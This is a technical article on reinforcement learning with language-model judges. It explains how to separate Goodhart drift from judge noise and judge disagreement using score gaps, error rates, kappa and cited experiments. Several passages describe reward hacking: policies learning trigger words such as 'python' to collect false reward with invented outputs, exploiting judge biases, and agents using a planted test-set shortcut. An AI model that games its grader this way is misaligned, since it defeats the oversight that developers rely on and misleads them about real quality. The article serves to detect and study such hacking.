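# Telling Goodhart drift from judge noise and judge disagreement when training reward and evaluation scores diverge

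## Training against one judge and checking with another

Reinforcement learning is a common late stage in making a language model useful. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an answer key or a set of tests. Medical advice and scientific explanation have no answer key, so the score often comes from a second language model acting as a judge. A model that trains for long enough on one judge's scores may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Developers guard against this by occasionally having a different judge, which is not used in training, grade the model's answers. If the two judges' scores diverge, the model may be exploiting the first judge, but the scores can also diverge for ordinary reasons, and telling these cases apart takes some statistics.

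The model being trained is the *policy*. The policy is trained to raise the scores given by the *training judge*. Those scores are the *training reward*, which much of the literature calls the "proxy reward". A judge used only to check the policy is an *evaluation judge*. Papers tend to call it the "gold" or "reference" judge, but it is usually a model too and gets things wrong.

### From a prompt to an update

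The older form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will like. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and optimize the language model against those scores. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the optimization easily goes too far.

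In the newer form, a general-purpose language model does the rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version of this loop. For each prompt, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter open model, generated 16 responses, and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each one. The GRPO algorithm then updated the policy's weights, and the loop repeated with other prompts.

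GRPO compares the responses to one prompt by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so the update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely. A uniformly harsh judge doesn't affect the update, because subtracting 0.2 from all four scores gives the same result, but errors that differ between responses do. If the 0.6 response earned its extra 0.1 with a tidy closing summary that adds nothing, the update reinforces such summaries just as it would have reinforced a correct diagnosis.

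Judges usually work from a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for the particular prompt, each with a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (They phrased the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns credit.) In one version of their method the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

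$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the Important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76.

A rubric criterion can leave a lot to the judge. In *HealthBench*, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, one criterion worth 5 points is "Explains indication for insulin therapy". Suppose a response tells the patient that their pancreas may not be making enough insulin. One reader could reasonably mark the criterion as met, and another could reasonably want some reference to the patient's results.

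### Why there are two judges

Training changes the policy a little at every step, so developers save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. They can grade each checkpoint on prompts held back from training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps, with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and claude-sonnet-4-6, a larger model from another company, as the evaluation judge.

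The better judge was too expensive for them to train on. They list gpt-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $0.60 per million written, against $3 and $15 for the larger model, which makes the larger model 20 to 25 times as expensive. The training judge has to grade every response, so a run of 600 steps with 16 responses to each of, say, 100 prompts per step needs 960,000 gradings. Checking one response to each of 1,000 prompts at 30 checkpoints needs only 30,000. Even at twenty times the price per grading, the checks cost less than the training scores, whereas training on the expensive judge would multiply the larger bill by twenty. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also cite cost as one reason weak, cheap judges remain common in training. For checking, they used a *reference panel* of three leading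 models from different companies, run every 25 training iterations on 300 prompts per subject. They treat the panel as a stronger reference but state explicitly that it is not ground truth.

A second reason to keep the evaluation judge out of training applies even if the judge is free to run. Once the policy trains on a judge's scores, it can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, so the scores are no longer an independent check.

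The *gap* at a checkpoint is the training judge's average score minus the evaluation judge's average score on the same responses. It is easy to compare different responses by mistake, because the reward that a training program logs comes from the training prompts. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without their remedy, the policy's reward late in training averaged 98% on the kind of prompts it trained on, but the same training judge gave it only 72% on the held-back benchmark. Subtracting the evaluation judge's benchmark score from the logged reward would therefore add about 26 points to the gap that don't reflect any difference between the judges.

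### Goodhart's law and the curve of 2022

The worry behind this checking predates language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, developers optimize a stand-in because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. In their account, high scores on the stand-in go together with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features.

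Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Fresh human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

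They measured optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, taking $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, where one draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, it followed

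$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The second curve is a parabola with its peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$.

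Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, with both the gold score and the error normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the errors have half the variance of the quality, a 15-point rise in the proxy score brings a 10-point rise in the gold score, so the gap widens by 5 points even though quality never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of error could not explain their falling curves, and they attributed most of the fall to the proxy failing on answers unlike those it had learned from. When any two judges diverge, then, simple random error can produce a widening gap while both scores rise, but a falling evaluation score needs further explanation.

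It is less clear how far the 2022 result carries over to two commercial judges from different companies. In the 2022 set-up, the gold model's scores were correct by definition and the proxy had learned from its labels, so any gap between them was the proxy's error. Neither commercial judge learned to imitate the other, so a gap between them could be either one's error. Gao and colleagues also noted that their set-up left out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

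Researchers have since reported much the same pattern for rubric rewards. Yang and colleagues saw the evaluation judge's score rise and then fall, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw the panel's score level off while the training reward climbed. Whether levelling off counts as Goodhart drift depends on the definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for cases where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, and calls that an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also count cases where the judge's bias contributes increasingly to the score while true quality stays flat. *Goodhart drift* is best defined in this wider sense, as a change in the policy, caused by optimization, that raises the training reward without raising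 the quality the reward is meant to measure.

### Up fifteen, down two

In an invented example, a team grades the policy on the same 200 prompts at steps 100 and 400. The training judge's average rises from 60 to 75 points out of 100, while the evaluation judge's average falls from 52 to 50. The gap between them grows from 8 points to 25, a *widening* of 17.

The policy may be exploiting the training judge, which would be Goodhart drift. For example, it may have learned to mention every topic a rubric is likely to list. The training judge would give credit for each mention, even though the answers had become slightly worse to read and no more accurate.

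The 2 points may instead be judge noise. A language model sometimes grades the same response differently a second time, so grading the step-400 responses again might have given an average of 53.

The scores could also diverge because the judges have always used different standards. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain it, since the gap would have stayed at 8 if the evaluation judge always gave 8 points less. But suppose the training judge has always given most weight to completeness and the evaluation judge to brevity. If training makes the answers longer, the training score rises and the evaluation score falls, even though neither judge's standard has changed. Someone would still have to decide whether the longer answers are worse.

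The result also depends on which prompts, training run and checkpoint the team looked at. The 200 prompts are a sample, and another 200 might have shown a small rise. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes some of the chance variation, since a hard prompt is hard both times, but the policy may have got worse on the kind of question that this sample has too many of. The training run is a sample as well. Its random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the wording of the sampled responses, depend on a starting number called the *seed*, and the same recipe with another seed might have finished at 54. The choice of step 400 matters too. If the team saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, it had 20 to choose from by then. Scores vary from one checkpoint to the next, so if the team picked the worst of the 20, its low score is probably partly due to chance.

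Several of these can be true at once. The rise of 15 is not very surprising, since the procedure is designed to produce it. The main reason for suspicion is the much smaller figure of 2.

The *standard error* of such a number is roughly how far the estimate would typically land from its long-run average if one repeated the measurement many times. It depends on what one repeats. Grading the same responses again, drawing new prompts and training again with a new seed give three different standard errors for the same fall of 2 points, and the first can be tiny even when the last is large.

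A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For an average, it is usually the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. If the standard error of the fall were 0.5 points, the interval would run from −3 to −1, and the team could be fairly sure that the evaluation score had dropped. With a standard error of 3 points, it would run from about −8 to +4, so the true change could be a serious decline or a decent improvement.

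A team that acts on such numbers can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is calling drift when there is none, and it may lead the team to stop a run that was still improving. A *missed detection* is failing to call drift that is there, which lets the exploited policy go on to the next stage or to users. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Paying for more prompts, gradings and runs can reduce both. But none of these helps with the judge that prefers brevity, because it would mark longer answers down however many prompts were used, and the interval would only narrow around a difference between the judges' preferences.

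## What a gap between two judges is made of

A preference for brevity survives any number of extra prompts, because it belongs to the judge. To see how such preferences combine with noise and real progress, it helps to write each judge's score as a sum. Wang and colleagues, who built judges with known flaws in order to study reward hacking, model a score as the true quality of the response, plus a bias that depends on the response, plus random noise. Let $T$ be the training judge's average score at a checkpoint and $E$ the evaluation judge's average on the same responses. Then

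$$T = q + b_T + \varepsilon_T, \qquad E = q + b_E + \varepsilon_E$$

where $q$ is the average true quality of the responses, $b_T$ and $b_E$ are the judges' average biases on them, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$T - E = (b_T - b_E) + (\varepsilon_T - \varepsilon_E).$$

Both judges graded the same responses, so response quality counts equally in both scores and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A 25-point gap can therefore occur whether the answers are excellent or terrible.

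Writing $\Delta$ for the change from one checkpoint to a later one, the widening is

$$\Delta(T - E) = \Delta b_T - \Delta b_E + \text{noise}.$$

A constant difference in strictness appears in both gaps and cancels. This constant part of the gap is the *offset*.

In the invented example of steps 100 and 400, the training score rose by 15 points and the evaluation score fell by 2. Leaving noise aside, $\Delta q + \Delta b_T = 15$ and $\Delta q + \Delta b_E = -2$. These two equations have three unknowns, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much quality or either judge's bias changed. If the evaluation judge's bias stayed the same, quality fell by 2 points and the training judge's bias rose by 17, which would be Goodhart drift. If the training judge's bias stayed the same, quality rose by 15 points and the evaluation judge's bias fell by 17, meaning it scored the new answers more harshly.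 Quality could also have risen by 6 points, with the training judge's bias rising by 9 and the evaluation judge's falling by 8.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using one model to grade quality for both scores. The training score also added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The quality grades cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap is exactly 0.5 times the share of responses with the feature, and a gap of 0.25 means that half of them have it. If the scores come from two judges made by different companies, the quality grades are not guaranteed to cancel.

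### A large gap that hardly moves

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, give a good example of how much the size of a gap can differ from the amount it widens. They trained agents that operate desktop software by looking at screenshots and clicking. The judge that supplied the reward scored every training attempt, and so did a rule-based check, a program that inspects the result of the task. They tried their own judge, SeekJudge, and two model-based judges from other groups, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives pass rates in percentage points for one of their two base models over 75 training steps, averaged over three kinds of software. A positive gap means that the judge passed more attempts than the check did.

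| Source of the reward | Change in judge's pass rate | Change in rule's pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | +4.2 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | +25.0 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | +2.9 |

OS-Themis's pass rate started 16.9 points below the rule's and finished 13.9 points below it. That gap is large, but nearly all of it existed before training began. CUAJudge started closer to the rule than either of the other judges, but its pass rate then rose 25 points more than the rule's. Its gap crossed zero during training, so a team that checked only at that moment would have found identical pass rates.

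The rule makes mistakes too. Wan and colleagues took 71 attempts at other tasks where the rule and another model judge disagreed, and had a person re-check them without knowing which judge had given which verdict. The person agreed with the model on 48. So some of CUAJudge's 25 points may come from correct work that the rule rejected. I doubt this explains most of the 25 points, though, given how the policies did on held-out tasks.

 

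The same rule graded those tasks. Policies trained on CUAJudge passed 25.1% of them, compared with 30.2% for policies trained on the rule and 31.6% for those trained on SeekJudge. If the rule had merely been too strict with good work, the CUAJudge policies should have passed about as many tasks as the SeekJudge policies, which were also trained on a judge that disagreed with the rule. But the policies trained on OS-Themis passed only 25.6%, so a gap that hardly changes doesn't show that training went well.

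### Whether a fixed bias can pull the curves apart

Yang and colleagues treat a falling evaluation score alongside a rising training score as a sign of reward hacking. They argue that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant, which can't produce this pattern. They don't interpret the size of the gap between the two scores, because their evaluation judge isn't ground truth.

The argument is sound if the biases $b_T$ and $b_E$ are constant. Both scores then change by exactly $\Delta q$, apart from noise. This is a stronger result than necessary, because it also rules out the curves rising by different amounts.

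Few judges err by a constant number, though. A judge that marks criteria as met or unmet errs at certain rates. Its *false positive rate* $f$ is the share of unmet criteria that it passes, and its *false negative rate* $m$ is the share of met criteria that it fails. If a share $q$ of the criteria is truly met, the judge passes $q(1-m)$ of the total correctly and $(1-q)f$ wrongly, which adds up to

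$$f + Jq, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - f - m.$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, give this formula for graders whose error rates stay fixed. The factor $J$ is known in statistics as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes met and unmet criteria equally often. For two such judges the gap is

$$(f_T - f_E) + (J_T - J_E)\,q$$

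and only the first bracket is an offset. The second part grows with quality if the training judge has the higher $J$.

Suppose the training judge has 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, so that $J = 0.9$, while the evaluation judge has 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, so that $J = 0.5$. If true quality rises from 40% to 70%, the training score rises from 41 to 68 and the evaluation score from 40 to 55. The gap widens from 1 point to 13, although the policy improved and neither judge's error rates changed. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of Goodhart drift by itself. Scores that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence, since two judges with positive $J$ should both give higher scores when quality rises.

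Even that fails if the error rates differ between kinds of criteria. Suppose half the criteria concern facts and half concern presentation. The training judge has a $J$ of 0.3 on facts and 0.9 on presentation, and the evaluation judge has 0.9 on facts and 0.3 on presentation. The share of presentation criteria the policy meets then rises by 40 points, while the share of factual criteria it meets falls by 20. The training score rises by 15 points, the evaluation score falls by 3, and the true share of all criteria met rises by 10. Whether the policy has improved depends on whether the rubric should weight facts and presentation equally.

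The ends of the scale cause similar trouble. For example, a policy's answers to two prompts might be worth 90 and 40 points at first and 75 and 60 later, so the average rises from 65 to 67.5. The training judge scores them exactly right. The evaluation judge always takes off 50 points but can't go below zero, so it gives 40 and 0 at first and 25 and 10 later. Its average falls from 20 to 17.5 while average quality and the training score both rise. A ceiling can also hide drift, because a training score already at 98 out of 100 can barely rise, whatever the policy learns to exploit.

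A judge can apply the same rule throughout training and still change in average bias if the policy's responses change in a way that matters to the rule. The judge that prefers brevity, for example, gives lower scores as answers get longer. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model that checked answers without an answer key had a false positive rate of 32% on a weak model's wrong answers and 83% on a stronger model's, with no change to the checker. That study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it only suggests what happens during a run. The same checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If a checker like this were the evaluation judge, a policy that learned to solve hard problems would get credit for only about half of its new correct answers.

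Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out an evaluation judge whose errors change with the policy, and they look for other evidence in the criteria and the outputs. When the evaluation score falls while the training score rises, a constant offset or a uniform difference in scale can't explain the gap, but an evaluation judge biased against the policy's new style could.

The opposite failure can occur when the policy finds a style that inflates both judges' scores equally, because $b_T$ and $b_E$ then rise together and the gap doesn't change. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason before grading. The policies also received inflated scores from the evaluation judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

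### Noise that a policy cannot learn

Suppose random noise makes a judge score a response 5 points too high on one call. The noise on the next call is independent, so a response in the same style is no more likely than any other to be scored too high. One update may reinforce the wrong behaviour, but over many updates these errors don't favour any particular behaviour.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or on other features of the response, so the policy may learn to trigger or avoid it.

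In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random grading errors affect GRPO when each response is either right or wrong. A correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability $1 - m$, and a wrong one with probability $f$, so their average rewards differ by $J = 1 - m - f$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which makes the push towards correct responses proportional to $J/\sigma$. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, correct responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. If half the responses are correct, the push is about 70% as strong as with a perfect grader. When $J = 0$, the reward favours neither correct nor wrong responses, and when $J$ is negative, the policy learns to give wrong ones. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks also showed learning change direction at $J = 0$.

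Their theory predicts that with a positive $J$ the policy eventually gets as good as it would with clean rewards, but takes longer. Real runs fit this imperfectly. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, runs with $J = 0.3$ ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. In another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the corresponding $J$ of 0.4. Random error can evidently harm training, but it gives the policy no pattern to exploit.

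Random error still affects the gap. If a training judge passes half of the wrong answers at random and the evaluation judge is perfect, the gap is half the share of wrong answers. If the policy improved from 20% to 82% correct, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 9.

### Triggers that a policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. In each run they added one kind of error to the otherwise perfect grader. Afterwards they gave the models 500 new sums and measured how often a single attempt was correct.

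| Error added to the grader | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

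Passing half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points. Passing every response that contained "python" left it with almost no correct answers, even though the untrained model got about 20% right. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number. Passing every response that contained "Certainly" did less harm because the policy could open with the word and then do the sum properly, though it had little incentive to get better at sums once every response earned full reward.

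Harmful behaviour has to be common enough at the start for training to pick it up. Egashira and colleagues used different three-word phrases as triggers. To predict which would do harm, they compared the true grades of responses containing each phrase with those of other responses to the same question. At the start, responses with "reason step by" and "let me verify" were worse than average by nearly the same amount (−0.13 and −0.14). But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the base model's responses, and training with it as the trigger ended with 2% correct. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and training ended with 89% correct, because the policy learned to do the sums without using the phrase.

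A trigger also has to earn the false reward reliably before policies fully exploit it. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was much slower and the policies no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they didn't exploit it at all, probably because a policy that has learned arithmetic averages about 0.86 per response from honest answers, well above the 0.5 from this trigger but only slightly above the 0.8 from the more reliable one. Early in training, when only a fifth of honest answers were correct, even the 50% trigger would have earned more, so the policy must have learned arithmetic before it found the trigger. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the grader's flaw didn't affect it.

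An *exploitable error* is a judge's error that depends on a feature the policy can learn to produce, so whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the judge. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset that Wang and colleagues tried with rubric judges, the policy never exploited the bias. They suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in its responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a case with errors that nobody planted. Incomplete tests for programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, so the gap, though real, was an offset.

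### Choosing the best of 64

Some errors are specific to one response and don't come from a recurring feature. For instance, a judge might misread an unusual sentence the same way every time. A policy can't learn a general trick from such errors, but anyone who selects responses by their scores will still pick them up.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this *regressional Goodhart* in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their simple model, in which the score is the goal plus normally distributed error, also lets a gap widen while both scores rise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the training judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score then has a variance of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 64 responses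 scores about 2.6. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the score, so that response's expected quality is 80% of 2.6, or about 2.1.

| Responses to choose from | Training judge's score | True quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 0.52 |

An evaluation judge whose errors are independent of the training judge's would give the winner about 2.1 on average. Both the gap and quality increase with every row. If the training judge's error were noise redrawn at each call, having it grade the winner again would also bring the score down to about 2.1, so repeated grading is a simple way to distinguish this noise from an error that persists across calls.

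When a team evaluates a checkpoint, it grades new responses without picking the best ones, so errors tied to single responses average out. Selection during training leaves a gap on new prompts only if the errors are tied to features that recur across responses. For example, a judge might slightly overrate headings, long lists and confident wording. A policy trained on its scores picks up some of each along with real improvements, so the training score rises faster than quality does. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any imperfect measure is subject to this effect.

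Whether quality keeps rising depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how common very large errors are. Suppose that one response in 100 also contains a phrase that earns 10 extra points and has nothing to do with quality. The best of 16 then has an expected quality of about 1.35, but the best of 64 has only about 1.2, because nearly half the time at least one of the 64 contains the phrase and wins through the extra points.

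Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relation between measure and goal itself changes. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to unusual responses where the old relation no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores gives longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, so a team couldn't distinguish the two by the shape of the curves.

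### Training prompts and held-out prompts

All of this assumes that both judges grade the same responses. Subtracting a held-out evaluation score from the logged training reward, the mistake described earlier, brings in another component:

$$T_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{held}} = (T_{\text{train}} - T_{\text{held}}) + (T_{\text{held}} - E_{\text{held}}).$$

The second bracket is the gap between the judges. The first involves only the training judge and can be large even if that judge is perfect. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on the rule-based check passed that check on 56.2% of attempts at training tasks and 30.2% at held-out tasks, a difference of 26 points with only one judge. The policies may have learned solutions that work only for the training tasks, or the held-out tasks may be harder. Policies trained on SeekJudge did worse on the training tasks (48.9%) and slightly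 better on the held-out ones (31.6%).

The choice of prompts used to measure the widening also matters. A policy that sees a prompt often enough can learn to exploit an error specific to that prompt, such as a badly worded criterion, but this won't help it on new prompts. Wan and colleagues measured the 25-point widening for CUAJudge on training attempts. Each run drew 8 tasks per step for 75 steps from a pool of at most 24, so the average task came up at least 25 times. Some of the widening may therefore reflect CUAJudge's mistakes on particular tasks, and repeating the comparison on held-out tasks would show how much of it carries over.

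## How much judges disagree when nothing is being exploited

A widening of 17 points is hard to interpret without knowing how far the two judges differ on responses that training has not shaped. A team can measure this before the run starts by having both judges grade a few hundred responses from the untrained policy. The differences between their grades reflect both judge noise and inter-judge disagreement. To measure judge noise alone, the team can have one judge grade the same responses twice.

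### The same judge, twice

Language model judges often rate the same content differently from one run to the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models evaluate the same content over several runs with identical prompts and settings, and found low consistency across tasks and metrics. Newer, larger models such as Qwen 3 did better than Llama 3.1 but still often fell short of the usual standards for reliability. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses 10 times each, and their ratings changed with the random seed. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Consistency can then overstate how useful a judge is, because a judge that gives almost everything an 8 will usually repeat its rating.

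Noise limits how well two judges can agree. Suppose each judge has a usual verdict on every criterion and departs from it at random 5% of the time. Grading a criterion twice then gives the same verdict with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Two judges with identical usual verdicts would also agree with each other only 90.5% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of criteria, the share $x$ on which their usual verdicts match satisfies

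$$0.905x + 0.095(1 - x) = 0.80,$$

which gives $x = 0.87$. Their usual verdicts differ on 13% of criteria, and noise accounts for the rest of the disagreement.

Reducing the randomness in a judge's output makes its verdicts more repeatable, but it doesn't make two judges use the same standard. Rule-based programs have no such randomness, yet Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of the same answer-checking library disagreed on 49.9% of test answers. All of those answers were mathematically equivalent rewrites of the correct one.

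### High agreement, low kappa

The simplest way to compare two judges is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It can be high simply because one verdict is rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much better the judges did than chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its overall rate of verdicts but gave them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

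In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build predictive models from tabular data, with a shortcut planted in the public test set. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each agent's final solution was a reward hack. Some agents were exploiting the test set, but nobody was training them against either judge. In one of the three tasks the labels were coin flips, so an honest solution could not expect to beat 50% accuracy on new data. The judges' verdicts on the 420 runs of that task were roughly as follows.

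| | GPT judge: hacked | GPT judge: not hacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge: hacked | 41 | 8 | 49 |
| Claude judge: not hacked | 47 | 324 | 371 |
| Total | 88 | 332 | 420 |

The judges agree on 365 of the 420 runs, or 86.9%. But the Claude judge flags only 11.7% of runs and the GPT judge 21.0%. Independent verdicts at those rates would both be "hacked" 2.4% of the time and both "not hacked" 69.8% of the time, so $p_e$ is about 72.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.869 − 0.723)/(1 − 0.723), or 0.53. (The published figures are 363 agreements and a kappa of 0.52. The difference of two runs probably comes from the option to answer "unclear", which the table leaves out.)

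On the other two tasks, the judges agreed on 96.7% and 97.6% of runs, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.94. Raw agreement on the coin-flip task is only about 10 percentage points lower, but kappa is little more than half as high. Neither judge flagged any of one agent's 60 runs on another task as hacked, so raw agreement on those runs is 100%, but kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Kappa has its own drawback in that it can fall during training just because the policy has improved. If two judges each wrongly pass 5% of unmet criteria and wrongly fail 5% of met ones, with independent errors, they agree on 90.5% of criteria however many the policy meets. But kappa is 0.81 when the policy meets half of the criteria and 0.61 when it meets 90% of them.

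Neither statistic gives the gap between the judges' hacking rates, which depends on how the disagreements split. In the table, the GPT judge alone flags 47 runs and the Claude judge alone flags 8, a difference of 39 runs, or 9.3 percentage points. If the 55 disagreements had split almost evenly, raw agreement would have been the same and the gap close to zero. A baseline should therefore record how many runs each judge flags alone. Prasad and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this task to the judges using different thresholds for how much of a gain could be noise.

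Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. People labelled 31 of the runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. In the 23 clear cases where the two judges agreed, the human label matched theirs in 18. Prasad and colleagues had picked mostly difficult runs, so the human labels would probably match the judges' more often on a random sample.

### When judges give scores

Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no verdicts. For numerical scores, researchers often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is

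$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. *Spearman's rank correlation* compares only the order in which the judges place the responses. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose one judge gives five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The rank correlation is 1. The two ratings of each response differ by one point, so $D_o = 1$. $D_e$ is 5, so alpha is 0.8. If the second judge had given 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation would still be 1, but alpha would fall to 0.4. A constant offset like this cancels out when measuring how much the gap widens between checkpoints. Low alpha with high rank correlation is therefore a bigger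 problem for interpreting the gap at one checkpoint than for interpreting its change.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used both statistics to check an evaluation judge against people. They had trained 11 small models in simulated conversations where some users wanted encouragement for harmful plans or agreement with their politics. The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, rated how harmful each response was. The three researchers rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. They held out each researcher in turn and compared that person's ratings, and then the judge's, with the average of the other two researchers' ratings.

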